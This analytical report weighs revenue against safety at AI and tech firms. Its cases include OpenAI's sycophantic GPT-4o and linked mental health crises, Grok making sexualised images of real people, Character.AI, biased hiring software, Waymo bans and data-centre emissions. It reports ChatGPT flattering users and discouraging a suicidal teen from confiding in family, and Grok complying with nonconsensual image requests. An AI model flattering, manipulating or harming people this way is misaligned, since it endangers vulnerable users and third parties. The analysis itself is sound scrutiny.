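Users mocked the new version within hours, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the launch. No court or regulator was involved, so in this case the threat of lost sales and ridicule was enough to make the company reverse the decision.

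OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman had just complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. This choice is more awkward for OpenAI than the original mistake, because by then managers knew about the flattery and judged that the other improvements were worth more.

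Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. It sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. We can't tell from these cases how many of the people would have come to harm without ChatGPT.

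### What OpenAI did with GPT-4o afterwards

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems. Some users hated the new model, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, some of whom said they needed more time and missed its warmth (OpenAI, 2026).

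Altman understood the trade-off, describing GPT-4o as "a model that some users really love" and one that was harming others, according to The Decoder. OpenAI sold access to the people most attached to the model, though it could have stopped offering it as a companion and kept it only for existing projects, through the programming interface businesses use to build their own products. Respect for adults' choices would justify the same decision, and OpenAI gives that reason for much of what it now allows.

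In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer model was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could again act more like a friend. OpenAI's own analysis had found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. That figure doesn't show how many people ChatGPT made ill, but it is large enough that announcing success early looks risky.

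OpenAI's reversal was only partial, however. It kept the safer model as the default even though managers thought the model was driving users away, and the October update made it better at recognising people in distress. This is some evidence against the claim that commercial value always outweighs safety.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that newer models now had the warmth people wanted and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not mention safety. That share could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision. OpenAI gave up very little revenue because it waited until almost everyone had moved on, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that it was willing to give up revenue for safety.

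Legal pressure grew mostly after these decisions. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, a few weeks after it released GPT-5, and by November the company faced five lawsuits over deaths. Fortune (2026) reported that several states subpoenaed OpenAI about users' safety in June 2026, while it was preparing to go public. Florida sued the same month. Its attorney general alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings, according to PBS.

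Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The company replied that it had added parental controls, reminders to take breaks and protections for younger users. The states want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. These are still allegations, but a trial could reveal the messages about HH.

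OpenAI also has a new reason to expect a large F. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) connects the lawsuits with Meta's recent settlement over children's safety. Meta would pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). That case concerned Facebook and Instagram, so it is not evidence about how companies deploy AI chatbots, but some of the accusations are similar to those against OpenAI.

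### Sexualised images made with Grok

Chatbots can also harm people who, unlike ChatGPT's users, never chose to use them. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, to edit photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly.

xAI had reason to expect this. In August 2025 a journalist at The Verge had found that the "spicy" setting of Grok's video tool produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted any realistic picture of a person in swimwear or underwear, and did not check whether the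 person had consented, so the number of victims is uncertain.

On 9 January 2026 xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Payment makes offenders easier to identify, which could deter some people, but it would not help the victims of subscribers who made such images anyway. Free users could also still make images in the separate Grok app.

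Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, had opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January. The same day, X promised to stop everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok on the network to put real people in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards could still often get sexualised images of people, even when they told it the people had not agreed.

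The order of events fits the conditional version closely. Public anger led to a partial limit, which also gave people a reason to subscribe, and only threats from governments led to a limit for everyone. It is less clear that revenue was the motive. Elon Musk has long objected to what he considers excessive censorship, and a manager with those views might have allowed the images even if they earned nothing. Internal estimates of how many subscriptions came from the image tools would help distinguish between the two explanations.

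The women in the pictures could not punish xAI by cancelling a subscription, the way ChatGPT's users could punish OpenAI. Under the rule, harm to them hardly affects S unless advertisers, app stores or other users take their side.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, including ones from fiction. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it after Google declined to release their chatbot. Shazeer later said in an interview that large companies saw too much "brand risk" in launching anything fun. A start-up has less of a brand to lose, so S is smaller, and it may still find it worthwhile to sell a product that an established company considers too risky.

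In February 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer killed himself after becoming emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*, according to a lawsuit that his mother, Megan Garcia, filed that October. Character.AI's responses followed the legal pressure quite closely:

| When | Pressure | What Character.AI did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit | Announced suicide-prevention notices and other protections |
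| December 2024 | A lawsuit by two Texas families | Announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers |
| Autumn 2025 | More lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a bill in the Senate | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Lawsuits by several families | Agreed to settle |

The company must have started work on some of these protections before the lawsuits, because it couldn't have built a new model in a few days. But it had operated for about two years without them. Ending open-ended chat was a sacrifice, since it took the main product away from a group of customers. The decision was easier because that group was small, less than 10% of users according to the company.

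The parties did not disclose the terms of the January settlement, according to Dawn, so outsiders cannot compare any payment with what the company had earned from teenagers. The settlement also avoided a trial that might have shown what managers knew before Setzer died. The same month, Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit against an AI chatbot company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

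Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Futurism, 2026). In December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. The timing alone does not show whether the lawsuits, the loss of teenage users or competition from ChatGPT did the most damage, so it does not establish that neglecting safety ruined the company.

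The investors and founders did much better than the company. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal that bought out the investors and brought Shazeer and De Freitas back to Google. The families also sued Google and the founders, so leaving did not fully protect the founders. Still, anyone with a claim against Character.AI alone must now share whatever is left with its other creditors. A start-up's owners can therefore gain from a risky release even if the penalty later exceeds the company's assets.

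Users' conversations also became an asset for sale in the bankruptcy. Forty-two state attorneys general objected. Character.AI has promised to withhold the accounts and data of users under 18 from the buyer, but adults' data will be transferred with the platform.

### Job applicants who never chose the software

Companies also use automated systems to make decisions about people who have no commercial relationship with them. In 2020 iTutorGroup, which sold English lessons to students in China, set its recruitment software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, according to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law. The software turned away more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States. One of them applied again with the same details but a more recent date of birth and got an interview.

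The company denied wrongdoing but settled in 2023 for $365,000, or at most about $1,800 for each rejected applicant. It also agreed to new anti-discrimination policies and training if it resumed hiring Americans.

The software applied a fixed age limit, so many people would not call it AI. The case still shows how low p, the chance of being caught, can be. Rejected applicants normally never learn which factors the software used or how it treated anyone else. If only one such employer in a hundred were caught (an invented figure), the expected cost of a $365,000 penalty would be $3,650, less than most companies would pay to have the software audited.

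The iTutorGroup case is weak evidence that revenue outweighed fairness, because the company had little to gain by refusing qualified tutors, and prejudice explains the age limit at least as well as profit does. A system that learns from past hiring decisions bears more directly on whether revenue outweighs fairness, because checking it for bias costs money and the people who benefit from the check don't pay for the system.

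Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software without success, and alleges that it discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this. In 2024 a federal judge allowed much of the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim.

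Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. But if the supplier of a system can be liable, one lawsuit can cover applicants to thousands of employers. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. At that scale, even small payments to each person would together exceed the cost of a thorough audit, while an individual employer would still have little reason to do one.

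### A regulator that can stop the service

All these people could sue only after they were harmed, and most waited years for a result. Driverless cars are different because a company needs a permit to operate them, and the regulator can change the permit as soon as it sees a danger.

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101. On another freeway, a Waymo car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV decided that the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the construction-zone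 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo therefore loses freeway fares every day until the DMV is satisfied, whereas a fine would not grow with delay. Detection is also easy, because anyone on the road can see a car in the wrong place. The probability of detection (p) and the sanction (S) are therefore both high, even though nobody has had to prove an injury.

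Waymo then went beyond the order and also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the three areas outside California where it had offered them, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. This cost the company some revenue, but it might have expected other regulators to act if it carried on. Most of its business was unaffected, because its cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo had now halted freeway rides in California over safety twice in 2026, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, so the first halt evidently did not solve everything.

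In October 2023 the DMV suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. The DMV also accused Cruise of withholding part of the video. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

Stopping a service can also do harm. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026). If that were true on freeways, banning the cars would lead to more injuries if passengers switched to human drivers. But the figure is an average for all roads, and a car that enters a construction zone at freeway speed could kill several workers at once. The DMV had to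 judge that danger before there were enough freeway accidents to measure it.

A permit system would be harder to apply to a chatbot than to a car, which has one main task and can be seen to go wrong. ChatGPT gives advice on almost everything, in private, so a regulator could not easily say which part of the service to stop. A narrower rule might work, such as requiring a company to stop offering a model to teenagers until it passes a test.

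### Harms that never reach a court

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often companies put revenue first, because people sue only after something has gone wrong. If a manager at OpenAI had listened to the reviewers and rejected HH, nobody would have sued or written about it. The same is true when a company abandons a recruitment system because an audit found bias.

Court records also leave out many failures. A rejected applicant may not know there is anything to sue over, a bereaved family may not think to read the chat history, and a settlement can keep the company's messages secret.

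The driverless-car figures are more useful because they include miles driven as well as crashes, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate and compare it with the rate for human drivers. They can't calculate a rate from the nearly 50 crises among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, because journalists found only the people who came forward or whose families did. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania does provide a rate, but it needs a comparison with similar people who don't use ChatGPT. If OpenAI published the same measurement for each new model, along with how often people returned to that model, outsiders could see whether the company was still choosing the versions that kept people talking.

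## Energy, emissions and communities near data centres

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta publish their emissions every year, so outsiders can track these more easily than harm to chatbot users. All four also set their own climate targets before ChatGPT was released. They are unusually open. Saeri and colleagues found that few large companies even acknowledge environmental harm from AI in public.

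### Four pledges and two ways of counting

The companies sort their emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 comes mostly from fuel they burn themselves, Scope 2 mostly from the electricity they buy, and Scope 3 from the rest of their supply chain, including chip manufacturing and data centre construction.

Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* for Alphabet, Google's parent company, explains the two ways companies calculate Scope 2 emissions. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grids where a company consumes electricity. The market-based method gives the company credit for clean power it has bought, often as certificates.

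A wind or solar farm can sell a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, and the buyer may count a megawatt-hour of its own electricity use as clean. If the farm would have run anyway, the buyer's reported emissions fall while the power stations near its data centre burn as much fuel as before.

In 2024, Meta's purchased electricity caused 5,967,348 tonnes of emissions by the location-based method but 1,358 tonnes by the market-based method, according to Meta's *Independent Accountants Review Report* (2025).

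| Company | Main climate pledge | Latest total, market-based (million tonnes) | Latest total, location-based (million tonnes) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Halve emissions between 2019 and 2030 | 18.8 | 31.2 | 81% since 2019 |
| Microsoft | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 | 21.1 | 30.4 | 62% since 2020 |
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | 80.9 | 98.9 | 58% since 2019 |
| Meta | Net zero in 2030 | 11.9 | 21.7 | 45% in one year |

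The totals are for 2025, except Microsoft's, which is for the year to June 2025. They come from Alphabet's accountants, Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), Amazon's sustainability report, Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Amazon's figures and, for Meta, Clancy's *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (2026). The 81% that the trade publication ESG Dive reports for Google seems to cover only the emissions that count towards Google's target. Clean-power purchases take almost 50 million tonnes off the four market-based totals.

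None of these totals separates data centres from everything else. The closest substitute is capital goods, a category that includes servers and new buildings. It made up nearly half of Alphabet's emissions and 43% of Microsoft's, where it had grown by 44% in a year. Amazon's data centre emissions are harder to judge because the company also delivers parcels. Purchased electricity is 5% of its footprint by the market-based method and 22% by the location-based method, but some of that electricity goes to warehouses and shops.

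A big rise in reported emissions can also come from better accounting. Microsoft's market-based emissions from electricity rose 945% in a year while its electricity use rose 24%, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026). The location-based figure rose 21%. Microsoft had stopped relying on certificates from existing projects and moved towards contracts that help finance new ones. It accepted a higher reported figure in exchange for contracts more likely to reduce emissions, which counts in its favour.

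Microsoft says it matched all of its electricity use with renewable energy. Its own contracts and generation covered 93%, and it counted the renewable share of ordinary grid power for the rest. Because Microsoft matches its use over a whole year, solar power generated at midday can offset gas power used at midnight. Google publishes a stricter measure, the share of its electricity that is carbon-free hour by hour. That share is as low as 13% in its Asia-Pacific data centres, according to S&P Global (2026).

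### Missed, moved and reworded targets

In November 2026 Meta became the first of the four to say publicly that it might move its 2030 deadline. Its executives said that AI had grown faster than they expected when they set the goal, that new clean power projects were waiting for permits and grid connections, and that low-carbon building materials had been slow to arrive. Those obstacles are real, but Meta also chose how fast to build. Meta has promised that its Scope 3 emissions will be no higher at the end of 2031 than in 2021. They are now about twice the 2021 level, so it would have to roughly halve them.

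Google has kept its target, but would have to cut emissions by 72% in five years to meet it. Microsoft has also formally kept its pledge, but its chief sustainability officer, Melanie Nakagawa, declined to confirm directly that the company was on track. She told Axios that sustainability solutions were not growing as fast as AI infrastructure. Microsoft expects the projects it added in 2025 to remove more than 45 million tonnes of carbon over three decades, or about 1.5 million tonnes a year, which is about one-fourteenth of its annual emissions.

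Amazon has more time than the others to reach net zero, and Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge* reports that it is keeping its 2040 date. However, it dropped an earlier goal of making half its shipments carbon-free by 2030, according to Energy Connects' *Amazon Says Its Carbon Emissions Fell for First Time in 2022*. On 17 November 2026, it added a target to cut emissions per unit of electricity by 65% from the 2019 level by 2030, as Hurst (2026) reports in *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030*. Amazon could meet that target and still emit more from electricity than in 2019 if its consumption grew to more than 2.9 times the 2019 level.

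If the strong version of the claim is true, a company will abandon an emissions target once the target slows construction. So far only Meta has come close to formally abandoning its target, but none of the four companies seems to have let its target limit how much it builds. They have paid for a lot of clean power while falling behind on their voluntary goals, which is consistent with both the conditional and weak versions.

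Water pledges have a weakness similar to that of certificates. Microsoft withdrew 13.3 billion litres in its 2025 financial year and, for the first time, replenished more than it withdrew. But half the water came from areas under water stress, and restoring a wetland in one river basin does not refill a reservoir in another. Microsoft acknowledges this and says it now wants to replenish water where it takes it. Alphabet consumed about 41 billion litres, five times as much as Microsoft did. According to Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026), the company replenished 78% of its freshwater consumption, compared with a goal of 120%. Amazon says it is 75% of the way to its goal of returning more water than its data centres use by 2030.

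### Clean power, efficiency and savings elsewhere

Location-based figures can understate how much a company has cut emissions. If a developer builds a wind farm only because a company signed a long contract for its power, the farm cuts emissions, but the company's location-based figure barely reflects this cut.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon have contracted large amounts of clean energy. Google signed agreements for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean energy in 2025, enough to supply a country the size of Greece for a year, according to *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026). Microsoft has contracted 40 gigawatts since 2020, and 19 are running, according to its *A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative*. Amazon reports 42 gigawatts across more than 700 projects. Google's operational emissions fell by 2% in 2025, although Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions,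 power use soaring* (2026) reports that its electricity use reached a record. These companies have clearly spent money on reducing emissions, although long contracts can also protect them from rising power prices.

AI has become much more efficient too. Google estimated that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. The newer figure was about 0.24 watt-hours, equivalent to watching television for nine seconds. Nobody outside the company had verified the estimate, and a median text prompt is a poor guide to the energy needed for training, video or an agent that works for hours. Efficiency also saves Google money, so the company would have a reason to pursue it even if it didn't care about the climate.

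The most ambitious defence is that AI saves more carbon elsewhere than it emits. Google credits nine of its products with helping people and cities avoid 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, more than twice Alphabet's total market-based emissions. The products include Google Earth, Nest thermostats and fuel-saving routes in Google Maps. Most of them do not depend on the frontier models driving data centre construction, so they could exist without most of the new emissions. The estimate also depends on what users would have done otherwise, which Google cannot observe.

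Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) warn in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that AI could instead raise emissions elsewhere. Greater efficiency can make a service so cheap that people use far more of it, and the same technology that saves fuel for drivers can help an oil company. Their assessment is based on a literature review and six interviews, so it identifies these risks without measuring them. Neither side has a reliable estimate of the net effect.

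### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Annual contracts do not help a company that needs power at a particular site next month. Microsoft is developing gas-powered data centres in Texas and West Virginia, and Nakagawa told Axios that the company has to balance climate goals against reliability and the need to get power quickly. Meta plans gas plants of 400 megawatts in Ohio and up to 1 gigawatt in Texas, according to a letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026). The committee warns that pollution from the plants could cause asthma, heart attacks and strokes among people living nearby.

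The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Elon Musk's xAI. In 2024 the company turned an old appliance factory in south-west Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus. The grid could not supply enough power in time, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without an air pollution permit. The Shelby County Health Department accepted this because it considered the turbines temporary equipment, exempt for up to 364 days.

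In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents local groups, photographed 35 from the air. Paul Young, the mayor of Memphis, said only 15 were running, but SELC's thermal images then appeared to show 33 giving off heat.

Assuming heavy use, SELC estimated that the 35 turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would probably make the site the city's largest industrial source of these gases. Nitrogen oxides help form smog and can worsen asthma.

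Measurements of air quality disagree. A laboratory hired by the city tested the air at three places over two days in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured. SELC objected that the tests left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Time magazine later reported that University of Tennessee researchers, using satellite data, found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the data centre were 79% higher after xAI arrived than before. Peak levels are a much weaker guide than averages to what people breathe over a year, and the area has other sources of the gas.

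Those other sources are part of the residents' complaint. Boxtown, a nearby neighbourhood founded by formerly enslaved people, is mostly Black, and south-west Memphis already has an oil refinery, a steel mill and a gas power station. An earlier study estimated that the cancer risk from air pollution there was about four times the national average. Any pollution Colossus adds, even a modest amount, affects people who were already breathing more pollution than most before it arrived.

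In July 2025 the health department permitted 15 turbines with modern controls and limited them to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Per turbine, that is more than 80% below SELC's lowest estimate for the original site. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and a local group appealed against the permit. The NAACP had already given notice that it would sue.

xAI says that it has complied with the law. It also promised an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater for cooling, which would reduce demand on the local aquifer, and Memphis decided to spend a quarter of the city's property tax from the company on nearby neighbourhoods. Young and the local chamber of commerce have defended the project as a source of jobs and investment.

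The company then set up turbines across the state line, at a former power station site in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second data centre, Colossus 2. The state regulator there also exempted temporary units for up to a year. SELC and Earthjustice, another environmental law group, counted 27 turbines running without permits and estimated that they could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Ten schools are within two miles of the site, and residents also complained about the noise.

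In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that environmental groups read as confirming that such turbines need permits even if they are portable. In March Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines for the site. In April the NAACP sued xAI in federal court over the 27 turbines it had already been running. Governor Tate Reeves had welcomed the company's plan to invest more than $20 billion in Southaven, calling it the largest private investment in the state's history.

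xAI plainly preferred speed to waiting for permits and cleaner equipment. It is less clear that it broke the law knowingly, because two local regulators had told it that it needed no permit. Their decisions fit the conditional version well: the company installed better controls in Memphis when its permit required them, and used temporary turbines again where officials allowed it. The officials had their own reasons to want the investment, so a company's incentives are only part of the explanation.

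### Projects that neighbours stopped or changed

In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted 7–0 against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre that local reporters had linked to Amazon. Many residents had objected to its use of water in a desert. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, went ahead outside the city limits with a new design that cools the computers with air instead of evaporating water. Air cooling generally needs more electricity, so the residents' success in reducing water use may have increased emissions.

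Two months later Microsoft withdrew a plan for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after local people objected, and said it would look for another site in the region. It was already building a much larger campus in nearby Mount Pleasant. The withdrawal probably delayed Microsoft somewhat, but the company could still build elsewhere.

In both places the neighbours had power because the developer needed something from local government before it could build, just as Waymo needs a permit to put driverless cars on the road. In December 2026, *'We are part of a community'* (Moore, 2026) described Amazon's efforts to give more back to communities as opposition to data centres grew. In its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026), Microsoft promises to work with local authorities so that its data centres do not raise other customers' electricity prices. Amazon cites a study it commissioned,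 which found that its American data centres already pay the full cost of their electricity. Promises like these respond to people who can block a project, a power that people suffering from climate change in other countries do not have.

### What if a data centre paid for its carbon?

Critics complain that companies ignore the climate damage a data centre causes, and that companies would build it even if they had to pay for that damage. A rough calculation helps to separate these two complaints.

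Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the computers at Colossus 2, then the largest AI data centre in operation, could draw 946 megawatts. Suppose that a site of this size ran at full load all year on gas power that emitted 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. (This is an illustration, not an estimate of what Colossus 2 emits.) Its emissions would be

946 × 8,760 hours × 0.4 = 3.3 million tonnes.

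In 2023 the EPA estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $190 of damage worldwide, with a range from $120 to $340 depending on the weight given to future generations. At $190 a tonne, the site's emissions would do about $630 million of damage a year, which no federal law requires the owner to pay for.

Two rental contracts suggest that the 946-megawatt site would earn between about $9.2 billion and $12.6 billion a year. The lower estimate uses the price per megawatt in a November 2025 contract, in which the data-centre company IREN agreed to supply Microsoft with 200 megawatts of computing, chips included, for $9.7 billion over five years. The higher estimate uses a contract reported by the Wall Street Journal, in which OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle about $300 billion over roughly five years for 4.5 gigawatts.

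| | IREN's price | Oracle's price |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rent for 946 megawatts | $9.2 billion | $12.6 billion |
| Climate cost as a share of rent | 7% | 5% |
| Days of rent that would cover a year's climate cost | 25 | 18 |

Most companies would therefore still build at these prices, though the charge might stop a marginal project. It would take more than 7% of profit, because much of the rent pays for chips and buildings. If a fifth of the rent were profit (an invented figure), the charge would take between a quarter and a third of that profit.

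The charge could still change how companies power their sites. At $76 per megawatt-hour, it is usually more than the gas itself costs in the United States, so it would make any immediately available clean supply much more attractive. But connections often take years, and five years of the charge would equal three to four months' rent. A company that had to wait longer than those few months for a clean connection would earn more by starting with gas and paying the charge.

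Both complaints have some merit, but they need different remedies. Making companies pay would mostly affect their choice of power, and would work best if governments also shortened the wait for clean power. If companies would build data centres anyway, that is a problem only if they pay too little or the computing is worth less to society than its price.

The calculation leaves out some of that damage. Cooling and other overheads would add 14% at the average efficiency of Amazon's data centres, raising the total to about $720 million. Simple turbines like those common at temporary sites emit more than 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and some gas leaks before it reaches them. The $190 figure also excludes the water a site consumes and the smog it causes.

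Penalties for local pollution would not make up the difference. The Clean Air Act allows fines of up to about $124,000 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the 27 unpermitted turbines as one violation, the fines could cost at most $3.4 million a day, which is less than a seventh of the site's daily rent even at IREN's price.

A single total also doesn't show who is harmed. Most victims of climate change will live far from any data centre, while nitrogen oxides affect people within a few miles. A company could pay the US Treasury $630 million a year without making the air in Southaven any cleaner. Catalytic controls like those in the Memphis permit would do more for the children at the ten nearby schools, and a regulator can require these controls before the turbines start.

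## Share prices, customers, managers and staff

Regulators can require cleaner turbines because a company needs their permission to run them. An AI company also needs people to buy its products, work for it and finance it, and any of them can refuse. Dario Amodei's "race to the top" depends on enough of them preferring the safer company.

### How a race to the top would work

In Amodei's account, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits join because of it, and the companies those recruits turned down become interested in copying it. Amodei is less sure about customers and the press, which he says only "sometimes" have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic has published.

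Such a race would last if dropping a safety practice lost a company more revenue than it saved. Suppose a practice costs a company 2% of its revenue, and a company without it loses 3% of its revenue to rivals that have it. Every company then adopts the practice and keeps it, even though it no longer attracts customers, because dropping it would save 2% and lose 3%. If only half the customers who care would notice, dropping it would lose just 1.5%, and the practice would disappear. A race to the top therefore best protects the safety practices that outsiders can see. They can test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but not how carefully a company handles a model that only its own staff use.

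Some evidence suggests that companies copy their rivals' safety policies. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind released policies similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy after Anthropic published it. But governments were also asking for such policies. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, days before 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish theirs. Copying can also lower standards. In 2025, OpenAI and Google made their safeguards depend on rivals' behaviour, and Anthropic did something similar in 2026.

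Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for a leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's conduct is therefore hard to interpret, because a release that keeps the company in front earns revenue and, if Amodei is right, also helps safety.

### Why one good day on the stock market proves little

According to Nolan, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening on 30 November 2026, after Amodei announced the training delay. Europa Press' *Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa* (2026) credits the announcement with a rise of as much as 12%, from $91.88 to $103. If the announcement did cause the rise, investors rewarded Anthropic for delaying training.

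Economists test such explanations with an event study. They first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, usually from several months of daily prices:

expected return = a + b × market return.

Here a is the share's usual drift and b is its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Researchers then compare it with the share's ordinary unexplained moves. An abnormal return of 3% is unusual for a share whose unexplained moves are typically 1% a day, but not for one whose moves are typically 5%.

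Anthropic had listed on 19 November, so there were only six trading days before the announcement, far too few to estimate a and b. A cruder method sets a to 0 and b to 1, and so subtracts the market's return from Anthropic's. The figures for the two days come from two EconoTimes articles, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) and *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

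| Trading day | Anthropic | Nasdaq Composite | Abnormal return | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 27 November | +10.98% | +2.31% | +8.67% | No delay announced yet |
| Monday 30 November | +15.86% | +1.45% | +14.41% | The delay, and reports about encryption |

The choice of b hardly changes the result. If Anthropic's shares were twice as sensitive as the market, Monday's abnormal return would still be about 13%. A bigger problem is that the shares beat the market by almost 9% on Friday without any announcement of a delay. If unexplained moves of 8% were typical for this share (an invented figure), Monday's rise would narrowly fail the usual test of statistical significance.

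A competing explanation came from rumours, spread by people in the industry over the weekend, that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026) linked the shares to a cryptic post by one of the company's security engineers. The post appeared about three hours before Axios published its report on the delay, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). On Monday Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, thinks the encryption story was the main reason for the rise. More than half of Monday's gain came after the opening.

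Even on a day without other news, the cost of the delay would have been hard to see in the share price. If the delay cost Anthropic $770 million in revenue, as in the earlier illustration, and investors valued the company at $1 trillion, the loss would be less than 0.1% of its value. Investors may also have taken the delay as a sign that the next model was powerful, or that the government was now less likely to intervene, in which case a rise in the share price would not mean that they valued safety for its own sake.

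A better study would pool similar news from many companies, so that unrelated events averaged out. Kamiya and colleagues did this for data theft in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (2021). They found that companies lost about 1% of their market value when hackers took customers' financial information. Reliably detecting an average effect of that size takes about 50 events if a share's unexplained daily moves are typically 2.5%, and about 500 if they are 8%.

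Few events at frontier AI companies can show how share prices respond to safety problems. OpenAI had no listed shares when it paused training in August and September, and a safety incident at Google or Microsoft affects only part of a very large business. Alphabet lost nearly 8% of its value in a day in February 2023, after its chatbot Bard made a factual mistake in an advertisement. But investors were worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, and that worry would push a company to move faster.

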